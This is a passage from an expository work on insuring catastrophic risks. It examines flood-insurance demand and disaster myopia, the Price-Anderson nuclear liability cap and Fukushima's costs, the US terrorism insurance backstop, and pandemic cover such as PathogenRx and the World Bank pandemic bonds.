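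Low interest rates on risky loans could mean that bankers have forgotten the last crisis, that they expect a rescue, or that their shareholders gain from gambling, so bank lending alone cannot show which explanation is right. Homeowners and small investors provide better evidence because they risk their own money and receive no bonus for ignoring danger. Their fear also fades, so disaster myopia does not depend on bonuses or bank rescues, although those may have mattered more inside banks.

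### Forgetting, learning, disaster aid or price

Homeowners may go without flood insurance partly because it costs more than the damage they can expect. Gallagher reports that most premiums were 30 to 40 percent above expected damage, to cover the programme's expenses. A house with a 1 percent yearly chance of a flood that does $100,000 of damage has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so a policy might cost $1,350 a year.

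An owner who has half forgotten the last flood and puts the yearly chance of another at 0.3 percent expects the policy to pay only $300 a year. A second owner knows the true chance but values the policy at $400 because they expect $60,000 of government aid that only the uninsured can get. Economists call this effect charity hazard. A third agrees that the cover is worth $1,000, or somewhat more for peace of mind, but thinks the $1,350 price is too high or needs the money for car insurance. All three stay uninsured, so we can't infer their reasons from a low number of policies. Changes in demand over time are better evidence.

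Premiums barely moved after a flood, so they cannot explain why demand rose and then fell. High premiums can help explain why demand is low in ordinary years, but many owners also turned down policies that cost less than they could expect to get back. When Congress reduced the subsidies for one vulnerable group, about 27 percent cancelled in response to the higher price, even though the insurance was still a good deal on average given their expected losses.

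Charity hazard has a similar limit. The federal government provided $88.4 billion in relief after Katrina, according to Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, more than private insurers paid for wind damage and the flood programme paid for flooding combined. Much disaster aid goes to local governments to clear debris and repair public buildings, while households mostly get cheap loans and some cash for emergency costs. An owner who saw the Katrina total might well decide against insurance, and *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* suggests that many households wrongly expect the government to give them enough.

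If people always expected generous aid, demand for insurance would stay low every year rather than jump and then decline. Victims might learn from a flood how little aid they get, which could cause the jump, but they would have to forget this for demand to fall again. Federal rules also require some recipients of aid to buy flood insurance. This may explain part of the increase in flooded towns, but not the increase in dry towns where residents only saw the flood on television.

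Biased memory is hard to distinguish from reasonable learning. Guttentag and Herring conceded that someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability will also lower their estimate of the risk after each quiet year. They accepted that if the probability of a crisis is unknown, nobody can prove that a bank underestimated it, even after the crisis has happened. Economies change as well, so a banker in 1975 had some excuse for thinking that the 1930s were no longer a guide.

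For floods this excuse is weaker, because most communities have decades of records and the landscape changes slowly. Gallagher tested a standard learning rule, in which someone who has seen *S* floods in *t* years estimates the yearly chance of a flood as *(S + a) / (t + a + b)*, where *a* and *b* represent the person's initial beliefs. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, a newcomer starts with an estimate of 10 percent. A long-standing resident who has seen 5 floods in 50 years has the same estimate. After another flood, the resident's estimate rises only to 11.5 percent, while the newcomer's rises to 18 percent. After ten more years without a flood, both are back near 10 percent.

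Actual demand for flood insurance was more like the newcomer's. When Gallagher assumed that everyone used the full record of floods since 1958, the rule predicted a smaller jump and a slower decline in demand than the data show. The rule fitted best when older floods counted for less than recent ones. People may forget older floods, or new residents may never have learned about them. A version in which nobody forgot could also match the data, provided that people moved at normal rates and newcomers knew nothing of earlier floods.

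The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which have more new residents, but the jump was no larger in counties that many people moved to. The dry towns offer a better test, because a careful learner should respond more to a flood in a place with a similar flood history than to one in a place with a different history. Gallagher found no such difference. People seem to have responded to how vivid the news was, as the availability shortcut implies, rather than to how relevant it was to their own risk.

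Flood premiums and beliefs about flood risk can both affect house prices, as they did in New York. Gibson, Mullins and Hill (2019) studied property sales there from 2003 to 2017 and found that prices fell after a law raised flood premiums, after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and after new flood maps were introduced. Homes that Sandy had not flooded but the new maps placed in the flood zone lost 18 percent of their value. This loss must therefore have come from what buyers learned from the maps about future floods and premiums.

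### Making people buy, or reminding them

The most direct remedy for a fading sense of danger is to make flood insurance compulsory. Since the 1970s, owners with federally backed mortgages have had to buy it if their home lies in a zone with at least a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding, but enforcement has been weak. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, FEMA found that 84 percent of affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, and that 45 percent of these uninsured owners were legally required to have it. Lenders ask for proof of insurance when they make a loan but may not check again, and they often sell the loan to a bank in another part of the country.

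If the rule worked well, policies inside these zones should last much longer than those outside, where buying is voluntary. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference. Even perfect enforcement would not reach people who own their homes without a mortgage or live just outside the mapped zones.

Insurers could also sell cover for several years at a time, so that people who buy it soon after a flood are still insured when their fear fades. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues proposed contracts of three, five or ten years that would stay with the house when its owner moved. In *Long-Term Property Insurance*, Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2010) argued that such contracts would also cut administrative costs and encourage owners to protect their homes. If raising a boiler above the likely water level costs $1,500 and saves $200 a year in premiums, the owner recovers the cost in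 seven and a half years, but a one-year policy gives no assurance that the discount will last that long.

A private insurer would struggle to guarantee a price for ten years because its reinsurance costs can jump after any large disaster. The federal programme can borrow from the Treasury, so it could take that risk more easily, but its standard policy still lasts one year. Gallagher adds that longer contracts would help only if people underinsure in normal times, because some buyers overreact to a flood they saw on the news and would be stuck with cover they don't need.

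A cheaper approach is to state the chance of a flood over many years instead of one. A 1 percent yearly chance is a 22 percent chance over 25 years and a 26 percent chance over a 30-year mortgage. People who treat 1 percent as zero may still worry about one in four. A study of New York homeowners after Sandy recommended this kind of wording, according to Insurance Journal's *How to Increase Flood Insurance Take-Up Using Behavioral Economics Insights* (2021). Psychologists call it broad bracketing. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes the choice it is meant to influence as one between a small certain cost and a small chance of a much larger one. Support for the method comes mainly from surveys and experiments, which do not show whether people would still be paying premiums five years later.

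FEMA has concentrated on price. Its old premiums depended largely on broad flood zones, so two houses in the same zone could pay similar amounts even if one stood much closer to the river. In October 2021 it introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which takes account of each building's distance from water, its elevation and the cost of rebuilding it. New customers pay the full price from the start, but most existing customers whose premiums are too low face increases of up to 18 percent a year, the legal limit, so a premium that needs to double takes five years to do so.

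Accurate prices give owners and builders a better idea of the danger, but higher prices may drive away people who already doubt that they need cover. The programme had 5.65 million policies at the end of 2010, about 5 million when the reform began and about 4.7 million by 2024. Most of the decline came before the new prices, so the prices cannot be the main cause. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), who studied the programme's policies and claims, note that many households at risk have no flood insurance and that few people buy it where the law does not require it.

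By September 2026, properties at severe risk of flooding outnumbered federal policies by more than three to one, according to *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (Insurance Business, 2026). The gap was widest in inland communities that FEMA's maps miss, where the purchase rule does not apply and people have less money for premiums. *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (Phillis and Wildeman, 2026) describes the difficulty of keeping cover affordable without costing taxpayers too much. The federal programme also depends on repeated renewals by Congress. *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026) reported in October that the latest renewal would last only two more months.

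Federal disaster aid may soon shrink too. *FEMA retreats from disaster response and launches a tool* (Lucas, 2026) reported that FEMA was pulling back from disaster response while starting to sell flood insurance without brokers. If many households don't buy insurance because they expect federal aid (charity hazard), demand should rise once they learn of the cuts, even in places that have not flooded for years. But if they don't buy because they don't expect a flood, the cuts will do little to raise demand until the next flood, when uninsured families will have less help.

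## Nuclear power and liability capped by law

Homeowners tend to forget about floods they have not seen recently. In the 1950s, by contrast, fear of an accident kept private companies in the United States from building commercial nuclear reactors, even though the country had none yet and so had never had an accident at one.

### Why companies would not build without a limit

A 1954 law allowed American companies to own reactors, and the government hoped that electric utilities would build them. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the government that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no past claims to base a price on. They pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per site, less than 1 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

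A judgment-proof firm, with too few assets to pay most of the damages, might have gone ahead anyway. But a single accident could have cost the big utilities everything they owned, including dams, coal plants and power lines worth far more than one reactor. Companies that sold reactors, such as General Electric and Westinghouse, could also expect lawsuits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that the risk-sharing available at the time gave firms no assurance that claims would stay within their resources.

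Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes the law's two aims as guaranteeing money for victims and removing a barrier to private investment. Operators bought the $60 million of insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody owed victims anything above $560 million. Lawmakers expected the arrangement to last ten years, but Congress has kept extending it. The latest extension, part of a 2024 spending law, runs to 31 December 2065.

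People living near a nuclear plant cannot buy extra insurance against an accident. All American property and liability policies exclude such accidents because the Act covers them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damage exceeds the Act's limit, a family whose house becomes uninhabitable cannot claim the shortfall from its own insurer.

### Three layers of money

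By 1982 the industry's own money had replaced the government's $500 million for large reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in 2025, describes the present system:

1. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year.
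2. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They pay up to about $158 million per reactor in what the law calls retrospective premiums. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this layer holds $15.0 billion. If that is not enough, owners can owe a 5 percent surcharge.
3. Above about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress must then consider further relief, but the law does not specify where the money would come from.

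In exchange for the cap on their liability, nuclear plant owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Retrospective premiums avoid the cost of keeping capital idle, which makes hurricane and earthquake cover so expensive. If investors wanted an extra 8 percent a year, as in the wildfire example, for keeping $15.8 billion ready, the second layer would cost nearly $1.3 billion a year, or about $13 million per reactor. Under the Act it costs almost nothing until an accident happens. But reactor owners then have to pay at a bad time for them. After a serious accident, regulators might close similar reactors, and their owners would lose income just as the premiums came due.

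Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts, including some new small designs, are outside the second layer. Their owners need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. Limits in other countries can also be low. The Paris Convention, a treaty mainly among European states, provides for layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

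### A $50 billion accident

Suppose one large American reactor releases enough radiation to do $50 billion of damage to the public. The money would come from these sources:

| Source | Amount ($ billion) | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | 0.5 | American Nuclear Insurers |
| Retrospective premiums | 15.0 | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | 0.75 | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor |
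| Remainder | 33.7 | Whoever Congress decides |

Victims would also have to wait for compensation. To avoid ruining reactor owners, the law limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million a year per reactor, or $2.3 billion a year for all reactors, so collecting them in full would take almost seven years. In the first year, insurers and owners would provide about $2.8 billion, less than 6 percent of the damage.

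The limit applies to each incident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that it would rise to $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site failed, as happened at Fukushima in Japan. The same $50 billion of damage would then leave only $2.2 billion for Congress to deal with.

No American accident has gone beyond the first layer. The largest payments followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Some families sent back a total of several thousand dollars. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million.

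The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium as other owners. In the second layer, each extra dollar of damage costs the owner of a single reactor about one cent, and above the liability limit it costs nothing. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that this pooling gives operators no incentive to weigh the financial cost of hazards particular to their own plant or its location. They would still lose the reactor and its income, but those losses do not depend on how many people live nearby.

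### What the limit is worth to reactor owners

The limit subsidizes owners, even in years without an accident, if they would otherwise have to insure the damage above it. In the example, $33.7 billion is uncovered. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the expected uncovered loss is about $34,000 per reactor a year. At one in 10,000, it is about $3.4 million. American reactors have together run for roughly 5,000 years without an accident on that scale. Even at the higher risk, the chance of such a record would be about 60 percent, so the record does little to show which probability is closer to the truth.

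In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) tried to infer the odds of an accident from insurance prices. In the mid-1980s, owners paid about $400,000 a year per reactor for $160 million of cover. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that 70 percent of this premium represented expected claims, which gave them an estimate for smaller accidents. For the worst case, they used an official figure of $10 billion in damage, with a yearly chance of one in 1.25 million. They fitted a curve to both figures and added up the losses it implied above the legal limit. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, and at $22 million after amendments in 1988 raised the limit to about $7 billion.

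Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed in a comment on the article that it had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (2006), found that both papers had also left out part of the formula for the curve. The corrected formula gave a subsidy of only about $3,000 a year after 1988.

That figure follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the worst accident does $10 billion of damage and the industry must pay the first $7.15 billion, at most $2.85 billion is uncovered. Multiplying that by the annual probability of one in 1.25 million gives about $2,300 a year. The $10 billion counts only property damage, not deaths or injuries. When Horst raised the worst case to $500 billion without changing its probability, the subsidy rose to between $1 million and $3.2 million, depending on how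 the model treated smaller accidents.

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated the subsidy from engineering studies of two American plants. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million, and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. But that estimate is inconsistent with the paper's own example of a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years. The expected loss from such an accident is only $15,000 a year, and it would have to be forty times as likely for the loss to reach $600,000.

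| Estimate | Worst case | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | $2.3 million |
| Horst, corrected formula | $10 billion | $3,000 |
| Horst, larger worst case | $500 billion | $1 million to $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $500 billion | $600,000 |

The first four estimates are in 1985 dollars and use the limit set in 1988. The last is in more recent dollars and uses a limit of about $10 billion.

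Mistakes explain much of the gap between the first three estimates, but correcting them does not produce a reliable number. Horst's corrected version of the original model implies that each reactor has a 7 percent chance per year of an accident that causes significant off-site damage. With 100 reactors, that would be seven such accidents a year on average. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), Anthony Heyes called both early estimates unreliable, including the one he had co-written. The method assumes that the insurer knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought nobody knew them, and called the problem "symmetric ignorance".

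Insurers may have known something about the risk. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years. The official estimate was once in 20,000, and a later review of actual events found the insurers closer to the truth. However, a damaged core need not do much harm outside the plant, as Three Mile Island showed, so even a good estimate of how often cores are damaged is of little help in estimating the chance of a $50 billion accident.

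The estimates also assume that without the Act, owners would pay for all the damage, but many would go bankrupt first. In the $50 billion accident, a company with $10 billion of assets and $500 million of insurance could pay at most $10.5 billion, less than victims would eventually receive under the Act. A company with $40 billion of assets could pay far more than the Act requires, so the limit protects its shareholders at the victims' expense. Rothwell later concluded that, because of bankruptcy, the Act had provided no direct subsidy, as quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*. That conclusion fits the smaller company better than the larger one. It also leaves open whether either company should run a reactor if it cannot pay for the harm.

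### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japan never capped reactor operators' liability. Its 1961 law made them strictly liable for nuclear damage, except after an exceptionally grave natural disaster. But by 2011 the law required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per site. In March of that year, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government did not apply the exception, so TEPCO was liable for all the damage.

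In December 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion at the time. This included ¥9.2 trillion to compensate victims, ¥8 trillion to dismantle the plant, and ¥6.2 trillion to clean up contaminated land and store the soil. The financial security TEPCO was required to hold would have covered 0.5 percent of the total, and all of the company's net assets a year before the accident would have covered about a tenth.

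To keep TEPCO solvent, the state created a fund in 2011 to finance the company's compensation payments. It also bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares in 2012 for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the compensation money over many years, partly through their customers' electricity bills. The government hopes to pay for the land clean-up by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. Taxpayers pay for soil storage and the interest on the state's borrowing. TEPCO's earlier shareholders lost most of the value of their shares, but its lenders avoided the losses a bankruptcy would have caused.

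Japan's Board of Audit estimated in November 2026 that the state would not recover the money it had provided for TEPCO's compensation payments until fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and that recovery would take 15 years longer if TEPCO's share price stayed the same (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026). The auditors also warned that dismantling the Fukushima plant could cost considerably more than planned (Ziegler, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*, 2026). In December, TEPCO was considering giving outside companies a majority stake in its nonnuclear businesses (*TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz*, 2026).

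Victims still bear part of the cost. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026), and courts were still ordering TEPCO to pay damages that October. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable for the accident, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), which reports one group's settlement with the company.

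The threat of unlimited damages had not persuaded TEPCO to build stronger defences. In 2008 the company estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactors that later melted down stood 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for failing to prevent the accident, far more than any of them could have paid. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

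One company's decision can't show how operators in general respond to unlimited liability. But TEPCO could never have paid most of the damages, and it may have expected the government to rescue a utility that supplied Tokyo. An American accident of the same scale would also have left the government with a large bill. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, almost twice the American liability limit for three reactors.

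### Did insurance make reactors safer?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the American system has made reactors safer as well as compensating victims, and that AI developers should have a similar scheme. Insurers often hesitate to demand costly precautions because customers can move to a more lenient rival. But American Nuclear Insurers has no rival in liability cover, which reactor owners must buy by law. Its engineers inspect and rate plants, and it can add surcharges to the premiums of those rated badly. The ratings tend to agree with the government's safety reports, so they seem to measure real differences in safety.

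A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures, which share any surplus, so a costly accident at one plant leaves less money for the others. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to inspect plants and spread good practice. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

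Retrospective premiums give utilities another reason to watch one another. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, an owner with one reactor is 94 times as likely to pay for another company's accident as for its own. If each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance per year of a $50 billion accident, the owner's expected bill is about $1.6 million a year, almost all of it for accidents at other companies' reactors. Paying for a good inspection body could therefore be worthwhile even for a utility whose own plant was already very safe.

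However, the timing suggests that insurance was not the main cause. Utilities had shared liability through retrospective premiums since the 1970s, but founded INPO only in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. By then the accident had badly damaged public trust, and much stricter regulation seemed likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also began requiring utilities to carry insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, for cleaning up their own plants. Only the mutual currently sells that cover, so much of its power over its members comes from a public rule. Trout accepts that industry self-regulation depended on peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action, and does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

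Heyes argues that the moral hazard from the liability limit makes public regulation more necessary. In the 1990s, the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar limit in a Canadian court. The economist Ralph Winter testified that the limit made an accident more likely, but could not estimate by how much. American data don't provide a precise estimate either, because every large commercial reactor has operated under the Act, leaving no uncapped reactors for comparison.

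Some evidence suggests that owners respond most to losses at their own plants. In another study that Horst describes, Dubin and Rothwell did not find that plants in densely populated areas, where an accident would do more harm, adopted safety improvements faster. Owners of unreliable plants did adopt them faster, perhaps because breakdowns were already costing them money. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the regulator fined the owner about $6 million. The owner also reportedly paid hundreds of millions for repairs and replacement electricity while the plant was closed, even though nobody outside the plant had a claim.

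## Terrorism, pandemics and cover that insurers would not provide

Insurers feared a nuclear accident before one had happened, but they covered terrorism for years in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then cost them tens of billions of dollars. Insurers withdrew the cover, and within fifteen months of the attacks Congress had passed a law to restore it. Pandemic insurance was on sale before Covid, but hardly anyone bought it, and the United States has no public scheme in its place.

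### The cover that vanished after 11 September

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused insured losses of about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that. Warren Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that its reinsurance business had covered terrorism for no extra premium, and called this a huge mistake.

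Reinsurers now refused to cover terrorism. Insurers would have had to carry the whole risk themselves, so they began to exclude it too. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had allowed these exclusions. The main exception was workers' compensation, which by law must pay for injuries at work even if terrorists cause them.

Where insurers still offered terrorism cover, its price jumped. Jaffee and Russell give the example of O'Hare airport in Chicago, which had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The price per $1 million of cover rose from $167 to $46,000. If those premiums had equalled the expected loss, the old one would have implied a total loss about once in 6,000 years and the new one about once in 22. Neither looks like a careful estimate. Insurers had changed their minds about the danger and lost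 much of their capital in the same week, so we can't tell from the airport's premiums which did more to raise the price.

Terrorism also fits poorly with Berliner's criteria for an insurable risk. Attackers choose the time and target, insurers have few large past attacks to learn from, and governments keep much of what they know secret.

Construction projects stalled because lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group that wanted federal help, counted $15.5 billion of property deals that owners had delayed or cancelled.

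### What the 2002 Act requires

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. Insurers set the price, subject to state rules, and businesses may decline the cover. In return, the government promises to pay part of the losses from a very large attack.

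The federal government pays only if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, certifies the event as an act of terrorism and the year's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that the Act covers. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent of losses and the insurer pays 20 percent. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1 billion of claims from an attack would pay the $200 million deductible plus 20 percent of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all, and the government would pay $640 million.

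The scheme is capped at $100 billion of insured losses a year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, so victims are in much the same position as people whose losses exceed the nuclear liability cap.

The government charges no premium for this promise but recovers money after an attack through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. If insurers' own payments fall short of a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the federal money that filled the gap. Businesses that never bought terrorism cover must also pay the surcharge.

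The table shows two hypothetical attacks in which every insurer involved has losses above its deductible. These deductibles total $15 billion in the smaller attack and $30 billion in the larger.

| | $40 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $20 billion | $44 billion |
| Government pays | $20 billion | $56 billion |
| Surcharges the Treasury must collect | $28 billion | $20.6 billion |

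After the smaller attack, the government recovers $8 billion more than it paid, so the scheme works like a loan that all commercial policyholders repay. After the larger one, it recovers about $35 billion less than it paid, unless the Treasury uses its discretion to collect more. Taxpayers therefore subsidise cover mainly for the largest attacks.

Like the retrospective premiums that reactor owners owe, the surcharges avoid the expense of keeping capital idle for decades.

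After Irish republican bombs damaged the City of London in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism there, and in 1993 insurers and the British government set up a mutual reinsurer called Pool Re. Its members pass on premiums for the terrorism cover they sell, and Pool Re pays their losses above a set amount. If its fund runs out, the Treasury must lend it whatever it needs, and Pool Re pays for that guarantee every year. Pool Re has so far met every claim without borrowing. So British businesses that want the cover pay for the guarantee in advance, while American businesses pay afterwards, whether or not they had cover.

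### Cheap cover and a renewal still unfinished

In 2003, the Act's first full year, 27 percent of American commercial policies included terrorism cover, and by 2006 about 60 percent did. In 2025 the figure was 76 percent, but those policies accounted for 41 percent of the property value that insurers covered, down from 51 percent the year before. Small firms often get the cover as part of a package, while owners of expensive property turn it down more often. The Federal Insurance Office could not tell whether the recent fall reflected conditions in the wider insurance market or buyers' own choices.

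Terrorism cover is cheap. When insurers charge for it separately, it has lately added 2.3 to 2.8 percent to the average premium, and about 31 percent of the market by premium gets it at no extra charge. In 2025 each $1 million of cover cost $27 within an ordinary policy and $554 in a policy for terrorism alone, which owners of likely targets tend to buy. Aon, an insurance broker, credits the programme with cutting the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80 percent. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because reinsurers rebuilt their capital and no comparable attack followed. Reinsurance prices also fell in the years after Hurricane Andrew, without a federal scheme.

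From 2003 to 2025, insurers collected about $64.1 billion for terrorism cover, or $2.8 billion a year, excluding insurers that firms set up to insure themselves. That would pay for one attack on the scale of 2001 about every 21 years. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so insurers have kept nearly all of the money, apart from expenses and taxes. As with reactors, the absence of certified attacks does not prove that insurers overcharged. But if the chance of an attack on the 2001 scale were 1 in 50 each year, the expected loss would be about $1.2 billion a year, less than half of what businesses paid.

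The worst attacks, those using nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, remain the least insured. Insurers may exclude the damage where state law permits, and reinsurers offer little cover for it. The federal government shares only losses that a policy covers, so it pays nothing toward excluded losses.

Congress meant the programme to last three years. As its first expiry approached, the White House supported renewal only if the law made clear that the programme was temporary and that private insurers must eventually take over, as Insurance Journal (2005) reported. Congress has renewed it four times, and the current term ends on 31 December 2027.

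Both chambers of Congress have passed bills that would renew the programme for a fifth time, extending it to 2034. The House approved its bill by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. The Senate passed a different bill without opposition on 28 September, Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. At that point, the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

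The House bill sets deadlines for certifying an attack and, from 2029, raises the minimum qualifying loss from $5 million to $10 million, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. Businesses have reason to want deadlines because the Treasury never formally decided whether to certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

Delay in renewing the programme affects policies sold before it ends, because a one-year policy sold in mid-2027 runs into 2028. When earlier renewals were still undecided in the programme's final year, some insurers added clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if the Act lapsed.

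### The pandemic policy that almost nobody bought

In 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics, launched PathogenRx. It covered income that businesses lost in an outbreak, even if their property was undamaged. Marsh offered it to the industries with the most to lose, such as hotels, airlines and sports. Almost nobody had bought it when Covid arrived less than two years later.

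A hotel group with a 2 percent yearly chance of losing $50 million in a pandemic has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and an insurer might charge $2 million a year to cover it. A manager who buys the policy reports lower profits every year and may never make a claim. If a pandemic comes, rival hotels will suffer too, so few people will blame a manager who went without cover, and the government may help all the hotels. Disaster myopia would make the policy look even worse value. The sales figures do not show which of these reasons led companies to go without cover, and some may simply have found the price too high.

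A few organisations did buy other kinds of pandemic cover. The club that runs the Wimbledon tennis championships took it out after the 2003 SARS epidemic and reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years, or about $34 million in total. When it cancelled the 2020 tournament, it reportedly received about $141 million. By then other event organisers wanted the same protection, but insurers were excluding coronavirus from new policies.

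### Who paid for the lockdowns

Many business owners believed that their insurance already covered pandemic closures. Business-interruption insurance replaces income when a firm has to close, and owners, including restaurateurs and dentists, claimed on it in 2020. But most American policies pay only if the closure results from "direct physical loss of or damage to" property, such as a kitchen fire. Many also exclude losses from viruses, using wording the industry introduced in 2006, after SARS. Policyholders filed more than 2,000 lawsuits. Courts mostly sided with insurers, reasoning that neither a virus in the air nor an order to close physically damages property. North Carolina's Supreme Court, a rare exception, ruled for policyholders in December 2024.

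Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, brought a test case so that small firms would not have to sue one by one. It chose 21 sample policy wordings from eight insurers. The result could affect about 370,000 policyholders.

Many of these policies covered closures after an outbreak of a notifiable disease within a given distance of the premises, often 25 miles. Insurers argued that a few cases near a pub had caused none of its loss, because the national lockdown would have closed it without them. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument. It held that the government had responded to all the cases in the country together, so each case, including those near the pub, was an equally effective cause of the lockdown. Under the insurers' argument, a policy would have paid for a small local outbreak but not for a national one. The court also overruled an earlier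 decision that had cut a New Orleans hotel's claim after Hurricane Katrina because the damage to the city would have kept guests away anyway.

British insurers went on to pay more than £1 billion. They could afford it, but they had never meant to sell pandemic cover on that scale and had not charged for it. The ruling revealed this unpriced risk, as the September 2001 attacks had revealed the unpriced risk of terrorism. Insurers added clearer exclusions to later policies.

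American insurers said they could not have paid. In April 2020 their trade group, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, estimated that closures were costing firms with fewer than 100 employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. All American home, car and business insurers had about $800 billion of capital, enough to cover those losses for two to three months. The group was fighting proposals in several states to make insurers pay despite their exclusions, so it had reason to stress the size of the losses. Its estimate also included many firms that had no business-interruption insurance. But even a quarter of the lower figure would be a larger loss in one month than insurers suffered from the 11 September attacks.

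### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 while governments were still collecting money to fight it. The World Bank wanted cash to reach poor countries faster next time, so in 2017 it issued $320 million of bonds that worked like catastrophe bonds but were triggered by epidemics instead of hurricanes. Swaps, which are contracts with a similar effect, provided another $105 million of cover. Donors paid most of the premiums.

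The bonds came in two classes. The safer class paid investors about 6.5 percentage points a year above a standard interest rate, and the riskier class about 11 points. For a coronavirus, the bonds paid out only if twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began, cases were still increasing, and at least 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country.

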